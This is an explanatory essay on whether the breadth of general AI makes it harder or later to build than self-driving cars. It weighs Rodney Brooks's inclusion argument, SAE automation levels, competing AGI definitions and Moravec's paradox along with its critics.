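# Does the breadth of general AI make it harder to build than self-driving cars and other narrow robots?

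## Driving, robot tasks and general AI as goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is a machine able to do nearly everything that people can do. Several companies are trying to build one. Other engineers, sometimes in the same companies, are working on machines for a single job, such as a car that drives itself or a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin. Driving is one job among thousands, and general AI is supposed to do nearly all of them. Whether this makes general AI harder to build roughly in proportion, and means it must come long after the self-driving car, depends a good deal on what people mean by a skill, by general AI and by "harder".

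### Skills, tasks and breadth

A task is a particular piece of work, such as parking this car in that space. A skill is the ability to do one kind of task to a stated standard. The standard matters as much as the kind of task, because "can drive" might mean keeping to a lane on an empty motorway or crossing a busy city every day for a year without hurting anyone.

People can divide skills as finely as they choose. A licensing office treats driving as one skill, while an engineer would split it into spotting pedestrians, predicting what they will do, braking smoothly and so on. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016), from the AI company GoodAI, uses "skill" for abilities as small as opening a door and as large as understanding language. It also counts the capacity to acquire new skills as a skill, which is odd because a system that had it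 could start without many of the others. Any argument from the number of skills therefore needs a rule for counting them.

A narrow system is built for a single task or a small family of tasks. Rosa and Feyereisl add that it usually cannot transfer a skill from one domain to another. Ben Goertzel gives a more practical sign in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), which is that when the context changes slightly, someone has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works as well as it did.

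Breadth, which researchers often call generality, is the number and variety of skills that a system must have. "Levels of AGI", a widely used scale from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines it as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The scale treats breadth separately from performance, which is how well the system does any one task. The two are not quite independent, because lowering the performance threshold can make the same system count as broader.

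The Levels of AGI scale has only two categories of breadth. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third category, "broad", to fill the large gap between them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use a finer scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), with six levels from G.0 to G.5. At G.1 a system masters one task, such as a single game, and at G.2 it masters a closely related set of tasks. At G.3 it succeeds in several domains that require different mental abilities, at G.4 in most human cognitive domains, and at G.5 in all of them.

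Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the breadth of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, at G.1. They give G.2 to a driverless car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, for the tasks involved in driving and navigation, and G.3 to ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022. But they also rate systems on autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals, and the car scores higher than the chatbot on all three. The chatbot could attempt many kinds of task with a person there to check its answers, while the car has to handle a single family of tasks in traffic with nobody at the wheel. These ratings are two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but they are enough to show that breadth is only one of the things that can make a system hard to build.

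### Level 4 and Level 5

Driving has its own scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that most of the industry follows. It has six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car may operate at different levels during the same trip. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request, but Levels 4 and 5 don't require this.

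*Levels of Automation*, a summary from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a Level 4 system as fully responsible for driving "within limited service areas". Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4 vehicles. They already carry paying customers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, but only within areas their operator has approved.

At Level 5, the system drives on all roads and under all conditions. An older version of the standard, reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, restricts this to conditions "that can be managed by a human driver", so a Level 5 car would not have to cross a flooded river. It would still have to collect someone from a farm it had never visited, take an icy track in the dark and then join the morning traffic in an unfamiliar city, because a competent human driver could do all of that.

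Level 4 and Level 5 differ in the range of conditions a system is designed to handle, which engineers call its operational design domain. A Level 4 developer can shrink that domain until the system copes, by leaving out snow, motorways or the harder parts of a city, but a Level 5 developer cannot. The variety of possible situations, which is much of what makes general AI look difficult, is therefore a problem in driving too, and whether anyone has solved driving can depend on which level is meant.

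Even a Level 5 car would not be able to do the whole of a taxi driver's job, only the driving. The standard covers what it calls the dynamic driving task, which ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains as operating a vehicle in traffic in real time. That excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go, and other work, such as lifting a suitcase into the boot.

Robot tasks divide in much the same way. An arm that picks known parts out of a fixed bin works inside a domain that its designers chose. A robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, has to work in a place its designers have not seen. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet classes both the coffee-making robot and the Level 5 car as examples of broad generalisation, the ability to handle situations that the system's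 creators could not have foreseen within one wide area of activity. The level below is local generalisation, the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind. The level above is extreme generalisation, the ability to handle entirely new kinds of task. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for a form of extreme generalisation that covers the range of human experience.

### Three definitions of general AI

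Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems usable wherever "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as the title for a book by Goertzel, which put more weight on learning to solve unfamiliar problems. Current definitions still differ on whether to emphasize what a system can do or what it can learn. They also differ on whether physical work counts, which matters at least as much for a comparison with driving.

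The most demanding of the three definitions considered here comes from an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. It requires AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, take this cost to be $25 an hour, including running the system, a share of its training and a robot body where the work needs one. They also read the definition as requiring that such systems already be in use on a large scale. By this standard, cars that put every professional driver out of work would not count as general AI on their own, and neither would a machine as intelligent as a person that wrote well-cited scientific papers but cost too much to run.

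The skills required by this definition include driving and plumbing. To do a plumber's job, the machine has to get under the sink, feel whether the thread has caught, and cope with pipework that doesn't match any drawing, all for no more than a plumber would charge. "Nearly all" allows a few exceptions, so a system that did everything except plumbing might still pass, but one that did everything except physical work would not.

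*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. The definition deliberately excludes motor skills and touch, because the aim is to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". It takes ten components from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

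This definition includes several of the abilities used in driving, such as interpreting a scene, keeping track of one's position and reacting quickly, but no test requires the system to drive. It leaves out plumbing both because the work is manual and because most well-educated adults cannot do it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the machine with one educated person, not with the combined know-how of a whole workforce, so specialist trades are missing whether or not they involve the hands. The definition still covers things about plumbing that a householder might work out, such as why the bend under a sink holds water.

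The border between mind and body is less clear than this suggests. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also drew on research on human cognition to propose ten cognitive faculties, but their list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues on movement and speed, both of which a driver needs. One of Burnell's faculties, "generation", includes producing motor movements as well as speech and text, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement out. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, which is not among Burnell's ten, although Burnell and colleagues say that speed of response needs measuring and give the example of a self-driving car that must notice a hazard in time.

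Chollet defines intelligence without a list, as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks neither has seen before, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill is only the output of intelligence, and high skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. On this view, general AI is AI whose generality is comparable to a person's.

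Under Chollet's definition of general intelligence, driving and plumbing count as skills to be learned. Someone who has never driven needs dozens of hours of lessons, and an apprentice plumber needs a few years. A system that could do neither at release might still qualify if it learned each as fast as a person does. A robotaxi that drives superbly after an enormous amount of practice would earn little credit for it. Chollet says anyone building such a system must first choose the scope of tasks, and that choice determines whether the physical part of plumbing matters. He also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, which makes it awkward to ask when it will arrive.

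So "general AI includes driving" is true under the first definition and only partly true under the second. Under the third, it is true only of what the system could learn, and only if driving is within the chosen scope.

### What "harder" can mean

"Harder" may mean taking more research effort, meaning the people, money and new ideas needed to reach a goal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 that companies and their investors had spent about $100 billion on self-driving over the previous decade. A goal that needed ten times as much would be harder in this sense, even if a richer industry reached it sooner.

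"Harder to build" may also mean "built later". Dates depend on funding and starting points as well as effort, so a fairly easy problem that nobody pays for can stay unsolved for a long time. They also depend on the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the first existence of a capability, its wide use and the resulting change in society. An empty car could complete one trip decades before a driverless taxi service covers a country. Forecasts also vary with how the milestone is worded. In a large 2023 expert survey cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone who compares the dates of general AI and self-driving can therefore get almost any gap, depending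 on the two milestones they choose.

Finally, "harder" may refer to the data and compute (the processing used for training and running) that each system needs. Both can differ greatly between skills. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played 44 million games in nine hours, whereas a company that wants driving experience has to gather it in real time with cars on roads. The contest definition makes the cost of running the system part of the goal, so a machine could have every required skill and still fail because it uses too much compute.

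These meanings of "harder" often go together, but they don't have to. A general system might need far more compute than any self-driving car and still be built first, if compute is easier to buy than driving data. So showing that general AI is harder in one sense doesn't show that it is harder in the others.

One position is that general AI must be harder because it includes driving and thousands of other skills; Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call self-driving "child's play" in comparison. A second is that the difficulty of single skills matters more than their number, so one hard physical skill may take longer to develop than a great many mental ones. A third is that one learning system can acquire many skills together, so a longer list of skills need not mean much more work.

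## The case that general AI must be harder because it includes driving

A machine that can do everything people do can drive, because people drive. Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics since 1976 and has founded several robot companies, applied this reasoning to the timing of general AI in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a May 2019 blog post. He was responding to an article in which Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project and by then ran the start-up Aurora, expected driverless cars to join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks asked what this implied for general AI, because he considered a self-driving car "certainly a lower bound on human level intelligence".

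Replying to a reader under the post, he put the argument more formally: "A is strictly a superset of B", so A must take at least as long as B. Here A is general AI and B is driving. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. General AI can do whatever people can do or can learn to do.
2. People can learn to drive on ordinary roads.
3. So once general AI exists, a machine that can drive exists too.
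4. A machine that can drive is still 30 to 50 years away.
5. So general AI is at least 30 to 50 years away.

The first three steps are the inclusion argument, and they amount to an inequality:

**date of general AI ≥ date of driving**

Urmson's figure, counted from 2019, puts the right-hand side between 2049 and 2069.

The inequality holds even if nobody ever finishes a purpose-built self-driving car, because general AI would then be the first machine that could drive. But it only constrains the order of the two dates, so using it to predict one requires trusting an estimate of the other. Someone sure that general AI would arrive in 2030 could accept the inequality and conclude that driving would be solved by then. Brooks had a decent reason to believe Urmson instead. Urmson had spent more than ten years on driverless cars and was running a company that built them, so he was unlikely to exaggerate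 the difficulty. Brooks also complained that the people who expected general AI soon had no plan for getting there.

### What the bound rules out

Brooks compared his bound with the forecasts of the time. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of the people surveyed expected it within 5 to 10 years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2029. Both forecasts conflict with a bound of 2049. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, produced a date of around 2050, which is late enough for the low end of Urmson's range but too early for the high end. The 18 experts who gave a date in a book by Martin Ford had an average estimate of 2099.

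Brooks called the experts in Ford's book "on average wildly optimistic". The inequality can't support that, because 2099 is thirty years after the end of Urmson's range. He got there with an extra assumption, that driving is "a very low bound", which means that general AI will come long after driving. (Brooks was one of the 18 and had answered 2200. He later changed this to 2300, and told a reader that he chose the year to show how inane such predictions are.)

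The extra assumption may well be right, but it is a different claim, and closer to what people usually mean when they say that a machine with thousands of skills must be far harder to build than a machine with one. That skill-counting argument infers how hard general AI is, or how late it will arrive, from the number of skills it needs. The inclusion argument doesn't establish this. It shows only that general AI can't be finished before driving is, however many other skills are required. Similarly, a builder with forty houses to finish on one street can't hand over the street before number 12 is done, but the other thirty-nine might take another decade or might already be finished. Adding a required skill can't make general AI arrive sooner, but it won't necessarily delay it.

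One of Brooks's readers thought that a fully autonomous car would need something close to general AI. Another gave an example of why. A sixteen-year-old on his first solo drive sees a football roll into the road and brakes, because a child may run after it. In winter he sees a snowball roll out from where children are building snowmen, and he drives over it, because nobody chases a snowball. If driving constantly requires that sort of understanding, the gap between driving and general AI could be close to zero. Brooks writes in his post that a self-driving car doesn't need general human-level intelligence, though he told the first reader that he was "not so sure" about true Level 5. The inclusion argument is valid whether the gap is zero or two centuries.

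### Reasons to expect a long gap

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write, "Compared to AGI, self-driving AI is child's play." As evidence, they note that baby animals and tiny insects can cross unfamiliar ground without bumping into things, and that people have even trained apes, rats and goldfish to drive in a rudimentary way. None of these animals has anything like human general intelligence, so a machine that matched them would still be far from general AI.

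The animals do show that basic driving uses little of what makes human intelligence general, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon engineers will automate driving. A goldfish steering a vehicle doesn't have to join a motorway. What comes easily to animals is also often hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, so it is a poor guide to what machines will do first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that an ant walks over rough ground with about 250,000 neurons, while a DeepMind robot that had learned to walk in simulation still routinely tripped on flat floors in 2023. They also note that the OpenWorm project had spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons and hadn't got it to crawl or eat.

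The two authors don't rely much on the comparison. They used driving, walking, the worm and radiology to judge whether someone would invent the algorithms for their demanding version of general AI by 2043, and they put the chance at 60%. Their final estimate of 0.4% is much lower mainly because of the other conditions they set.

Driving can also be evidence about general AI without being a strict bound on it. If AI is going to progress from video games to nearly everything by 2035, it seems it should have learned to drive early on. No company had a Level 5 car in 2023, which should make an early date for general AI less likely. How much less depends on how surprising that would be if general AI were going to arrive by 2035. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of having no Level 5 car by 2023 was 60% if general AI arrives by 2035, and 95% if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard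 formula for updating a probability on evidence, someone who started at 30% for general AI by 2035 should lower their estimate to about 21%. If the first figure is 10% instead of 60%, they should lower it to about 4%.

The higher figure is defensible. In 2011, twelve years before 2023, neural networks were a minor part of AI research. A field that can change that much in twelve years might go from having no Level 5 car in 2023 to having general AI by 2035, so the lack of such a car is only moderate evidence against general AI by then.

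Steve Newman, a software engineer, gives a better reason to expect a gap, one that doesn't assume driving is easy. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 post on his blog Second Thoughts, he argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. A car has to stay in its lane before anyone can find out how it handles windblown rubbish, and it has to handle rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet many fire crews. Driverless cars had already covered millions of miles when people began disabling them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. Newman expects the same pattern in general AI, with each success uncovering work that nobody had anticipated.

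He also thinks that people count AI's successes too generously when they treat recognising handwriting, answering questions about a passage and passing the bar exam as separate achievements. These tasks are alike in that none needs much background, and a qualified person could do each piece of the work in a few minutes without revising it. Success at all of them doesn't mean that AI will soon succeed at a different kind of task, just as winning all four major tennis tournaments doesn't mean that a player will soon win the Tour de France.

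Newman's *AI is Racing Forward* (Second Thoughts, late 2024) takes this further. People judge AI on the tasks it can attempt, Newman writes, but there is much human work that AI systems "aren't yet eligible to attempt". His examples include managing a room full of eight-year-olds, writing a tightly plotted novel and sorting out a team that is performing badly. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent, played with team-mates or wrestled. It has been following preset plans and can't react to another person. Counting the sports it had left wouldn't have revealed this, because the untried sports need an ability that the others didn't.

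Newman calls this suggestive but not proof. One of his examples is an obstacle that did need a new idea. OpenAI's o1 model could keep up a long chain of reasoning because its developers had found a new way to train it, after making earlier models bigger had not been enough. A reader objected that some of his other examples show only what people have allowed AI to do. The reader thought an AI system with access to the company's email and chat history might sort out the team quite well. That is a fair objection to the example, since people can grant access in an afternoon, while a missing ability may take years to develop. But nobody can be sure whether the system lacks access or ability until someone lets it try. Newman was also describing the systems of late 2024, and his argument gets weaker with every new kind of work that AI takes on.

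### Which general AI, and which driving

The inclusion argument works only if general AI includes driving, and the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, doesn't require it. In 2019, one of Brooks's readers suggested that driving is more a reflex than a form of reasoning and that general AI might not be capable of it. Brooks answered that a machine that can't do what humans can be taught to do, such as driving, "is not as general as a human, so it is not AGI". That is how he uses the term, but other people can define it differently without being wrong. A definition that requires only "nearly all" human tasks could leave out driving.

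A general system without physical skills might still drive well, because the car would supply the body. If the definition of general AI leaves out movement, it no longer guarantees that general AI can drive, but it doesn't make that unlikely.

The words "can be taught" add another complication. If general AI only has to be able to learn to drive, as under Chollet's definition, it might not know how when it first arrives. Driving could then come slightly after general AI, breaking the inequality by the time it takes to learn. The delay might be small, but it leaves two very different futures possible. Purpose-built cars could master driving decades before general AI exists, or general AI could appear first in a data centre and learn to drive within a month.

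The standard of driving matters just as much. Several readers told Brooks that road beacons or central traffic control would make driverless cars much easier. He agreed that cities would probably change their roads, but said this had nothing to do with his argument, because he was comparing general AI with what human drivers do on roads as they are, which is Level 5. A taxi service that works in selected cities is a much lower standard. Such services already exist, so showing that general AI must come after them doesn't rule out any future date for it.

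No Level 5 car exists yet, so the stricter bound still applies. But by itself it shows only that general AI of the kind Brooks means hasn't arrived either. To rule out 2030 or 2040 as dates for general AI, Brooks needed a forecast of when Level 5 would arrive, and he used Urmson's.

### What Urmson's figure measured

A commenter on Brooks's post interpreted Urmson's interviews differently, as predicting that the technology would be ready fairly soon but would take 30 to 50 years to spread. In April 2019, Urmson said that small-scale deployments would come by about 2024, and that driverless cars would then "phase in" over 30 to 50 years. In another interview, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles on the road over the next five years.

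Brooks accused the commenter of "mining words to find a story that is not in them". He said the early services would run in limited areas, usually where a car could stop if it couldn't handle a situation, so they would not be Level 5. According to Brooks, Urmson was clear that Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. Brooks also flatly rejected the idea that tens of thousands of cars would be driving without safety drivers by 2020 or 2021.

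The commenter seems to be right about what Urmson meant. None of the Urmson remarks that either of them quoted mentions Level 5, and "phase in" is a natural way to describe a technology spreading. But Brooks judged the pace better. Urmson spoke of tens of thousands of cars in 2019. Six years later, in August 2025, Waymo was the leading American service and had about 1,800, according to an estimate that Brooks reproduces in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his latest annual review of his own forecasts.

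If the figure describes the spread of driverless cars, the fourth step of the argument fails because it compares when general AI first exists with when driverless cars are widely used. A general system could easily exist before people had replaced most of the world's vehicles. The inequality would still hold, but there would be no reason to put 2049 on its right-hand side.

Brooks has since warned against this kind of mix-up. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy all move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by jumping from one to another. In August, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) added that new research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take much longer. By that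 standard, his 2019 argument depends heavily on his reading of Urmson, because if Urmson was talking about deployment, Brooks used his remarks to date a research result.

### What Brooks says in 2026

In the January scorecard, Brooks notes that nobody claims to have reached Level 5. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the driverless taxi he had predicted, and that it arrived eight years before 2032, his earliest date for one. He doesn't count it as a true driverless taxi because the cars can get help from remote staff when they get stuck. The companies don't publish how often this happens, but he reports a belief that it is every few miles. Most people would rate these services Level 4, but he rates them somewhat lower because of the remote help.

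Brooks has seen the limits of self-driving cars first-hand. A delivery lorry was parked outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Three times, Brooks had to walk at the car until it backed off. He thinks a human driver would have understood the situation and turned round, and he infers that the car eventually did so only because a remote worker directed it. In December 2025 a power cut left much of the city without traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

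Brooks also has a new comparison, between driving a car and controlling a humanoid robot. A car has three controls, for steering, engine torque and braking. If a program can't work those safely, he asks, how will it manage a heavy, unstable humanoid with around 80 joints? A humanoid may well be harder, but the number of joints is poor evidence for that, because difficulty working the three controls was not what held driverless cars back. Brooks himself was in the audience in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a car had driven itself on the autobahn at 90 km/h. As Brooks told a reader in 2019, good average performance doesn't cover the unusual cases, and those delayed deployment.

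By July 2026, Brooks had loosened the terms of his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028. He had meant cars with no human help at all, but in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he also counts services with remote operators, as long as no safety driver sits in the front. He still expects to be right, because he thinks Waymo will be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and doubts it can add forty more in a year.

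That is a sensible way to score a prediction about taxis, but it would make the inclusion argument useless. If remote help were allowed, San Francisco would count as having had driverless taxis in 2024, so the argument would show only that general AI could not arrive before 2024, which rules out no future date. The argument works only if the stricter standard applies and a car has to deal with the lorry and the dark traffic lights by itself.

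Brooks's open predictions give separate dates for driving and for more general kinds of intelligence. He doesn't expect driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York before 2035, a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, or one that understands people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050. He clearly thinks driving is the easier problem. But these are the earliest dates he considers possible, not his best guesses, so the thirteen years between the taxis and the dog-like robot are not his estimate of how far apart they will arrive.

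## The case that one physical skill can be harder than many mental ones

Anyone who counts skills treats driving as one among thousands, alongside adding up a bill and recognising a face. That makes sense only if each skill takes a roughly similar amount of work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in July 2023, just after losing a series of bets on how soon driverless taxis would spread. He thought nobody really knew whether engineers should solve self-driving many years before they automate software engineering, as people sometimes assume. Humans evolved to be excellent at perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly, so driving could easily be as hard for a machine as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder.

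Christiano denied that he had thought of this after losing the bets. He said the belief that science is clearly hard and perception probably easy was fairly common in the mid-twentieth century, but had gone out of fashion well before he made the bets in 2016.

### Moravec's explanation

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, had changed people's minds. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move.

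Moravec (1984) had already set out the reasoning in *Mobile Robots*. Computers of the day did arithmetic millions of times faster than people, and some programs reasoned through narrow problems at about human speed. Yet a similar computer needed an hour to steer a robot across a large room by sight. An earlier robot, the Stanford Cart, moved a metre at a time, calculated for 15 minutes before each move, and took about five hours to cross a room like that.

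Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been evolving senses and muscle control for about a billion years, and common sense for perhaps a million. Abstract thought, which he called "little more than a parlor trick", is a few thousand years old. People are bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to match them. He estimated that a hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired into an efficient adding circuit, could add a thousand numbers a second. The brain has no such circuit for arithmetic, but large parts of it are about that efficient at seeing and moving.

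He then estimated how far behind computers were. From what neuroscientists knew about the retina, he calculated that the visual part of the brain does the equivalent of 10,000 simple retinal operations a second, while a computer took about two minutes over one. He concluded that computer vision was 100,000 times too slow, and that matching the whole brain would take a machine a million times more powerful than a medium-sized computer. (He made a slip here. Ten thousand operations a second is 36 million an hour, but he wrote 3 million, so by his own method the gap was about twelve times wider.)

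In 1984, Moravec expected the computing power available to AI to grow a thousandfold every decade. He predicted that at this rate machines would move and perceive fairly well before 1994 and match humans in 2004. Both forecasts failed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec rated the computers in one company's self-navigating vehicles at about the brainpower of a guppy. By then he had raised his estimate of the human brain's computing power a hundredfold, and he expected a cheap computer to match it by about 2030.

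### The order in which machines should acquire skills

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the explanation to predict the order in which computers would match human abilities. He compared those abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He thought computers would match even the abilities on the peaks within half a century.

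Much of the order has held up. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that they couldn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chatbots also became fluent in English before robots could look after themselves.

Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, thinks a skill's age can't be the whole explanation. Basic communication is very old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that being better at the skill must also have brought large advantages in survival and reproduction. An animal benefits at once from seeing better than its neighbours, but gains little from communicating better if they can't understand it.

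His version also explains why people misjudge difficulty. Strong natural selection for an ability leaves people with similar levels of it, and a task that nearly everyone does about equally well seems easy. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore treats a wide gap between the best people and the average, after equal training, as one sign that machines will learn a task early. He expects early automation of the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, of software engineering, and of novels and digital art. He expects plumbing, surgery and car repair to be automated later because they need dexterity. He doesn't think working in person is enough by itself to protect teachers and pharmacists.

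Driving is hard to place in this order. It is a very new skill and needs much less dexterity than plumbing. But a driver must constantly judge distance and motion and react in time, and those abilities are ancient and were always valuable. Most adults can also learn to drive acceptably, which by Erdil's test suggests that automation will come late. Whether Christiano is right depends on how much of driving's difficulty comes from its ancient components, and neither the age of a skill nor the spread of human ability measures that directly.

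Erdil also disagrees with Moravec's view that machines fall short because computers are too slow. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Over the first thirty years of life, or roughly a billion seconds, that comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 were trained with at least that much computation and on far more data, so if people still do some things better, their brains must be using better methods for those things. This makes it much harder to predict when machines will catch up, because Moravec could extend a fairly steady trend in computing power, but there is no similar trend for the discovery of better methods.

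### Whether the paradox is about machines or researchers

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in January 2026 that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A proper test, he writes, would take a sample of all tasks, grade each one for how hard it is for people and for machines, and plot the results. AI researchers concentrate on two kinds of task. They like those that people find easy and machines find hard, such as football, because they know a solution exists. They also work on tasks that people find hard and machines find easy, such as searching the web, which companies pay to improve.

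That leaves out the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and those that neither can do, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Without them, it will seem that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa, whether or not this is true of tasks in general.

Moravec's own figures lend some support to the idea that machines may have mastered chess before driving partly because people cared more about chess. He estimated the computing power of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equivalent to 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while the self-driving test vehicle Navlab had about 100. Chess had about 30,000 times as much computing power because it attracted sponsors such as IBM, although that power came from chips that could do nothing else.

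*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) makes the paradox easier to test by splitting it into four things that can be estimated for American jobs: how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the knowledge is hard to put into words, and how much more efficiently the brain learns than neural networks do. Scores like these are predictions about particular jobs, so confirming the paradox means comparing them with what machines go on to do.

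A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, gives another reason to distrust the word "difficult". It suggests measuring each ability on its own scale from 0 to 10, with each step a tenfold increase. In recognising objects, people might find level 8 easy and level 9 difficult. In manipulating symbols, they might find level 0.5 (about 3 items) easy and level 1.5 (about 30) very difficult. The numbers are invented, but on such scales a machine at level 5 in both would be far better than any person at manipulating symbols and nearly useless at recognising objects. Similarly, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans in general are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen looks brilliant because the rest of us are worse.

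Computer vision is a more direct problem for the paradox. It was a standard example of what machines couldn't do until around 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. The breakthrough also came years before fluent chatbots, although sight is much older than language. Recognising objects in photographs is only part of seeing, but according to the evolutionary account, even that part should have come after fluent language. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and that people who rely on the paradox would be unprepared.

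These are strong objections to treating the paradox as a law. Nobody can safely infer that machines will do scientific research before they fold clothes just because people find folding easier. But the case against counting skills needs only a weaker claim, that how easy skills feel to people doesn't determine the order in which machines master them. A few clear exceptions are enough to establish that, and multiplication and recognizing cats in photographs are two.

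### What small brains can prove

A different objection accepts that skills vary in difficulty but puts driving near the easy end. The ants that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare with a walking robot also use their 250,000 neurons to combine sight, touch and smell and to remember their routes. *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (2024) makes a similar comparison with honeybees. A bee has fewer than a million neurons and probably fewer than half a billion connections, yet it can find its way over several kilometres after about twenty minutes of practice flights.

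The human brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons. If computation is proportional to their number, as in Erdil's estimate, a bee's brain does roughly 200,000 times less than a person's. The rats and goldfish that learned to drive also have small brains. Finding a route and avoiding obstacles therefore can't need much computation.

This is a good argument about what it takes to run those skills, but it poses a problem for Moravec. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, judged the personal computers of 1999 comparable to an insect's nervous system but short of a goldfish's brain. If slow hardware had been the main obstacle, robots should have been moving about like insects soon afterwards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude from the OpenWorm project's failure that "Something's missing on the algorithm side", which seems inconsistent with their description of self-driving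 as child's play.

A skill that takes little computation to run can also be hard to discover. A thief who knows the combination can open a safe in seconds, but without it he might need years. Ants walk almost as soon as they emerge as adults, so they must inherit most of the neural circuit for walking. An insect's genome is large enough to specify how each neuron connects, according to Moravec's 1998 article. Those connections evolved through trial and error across enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, but engineers have only the finished insect to study.

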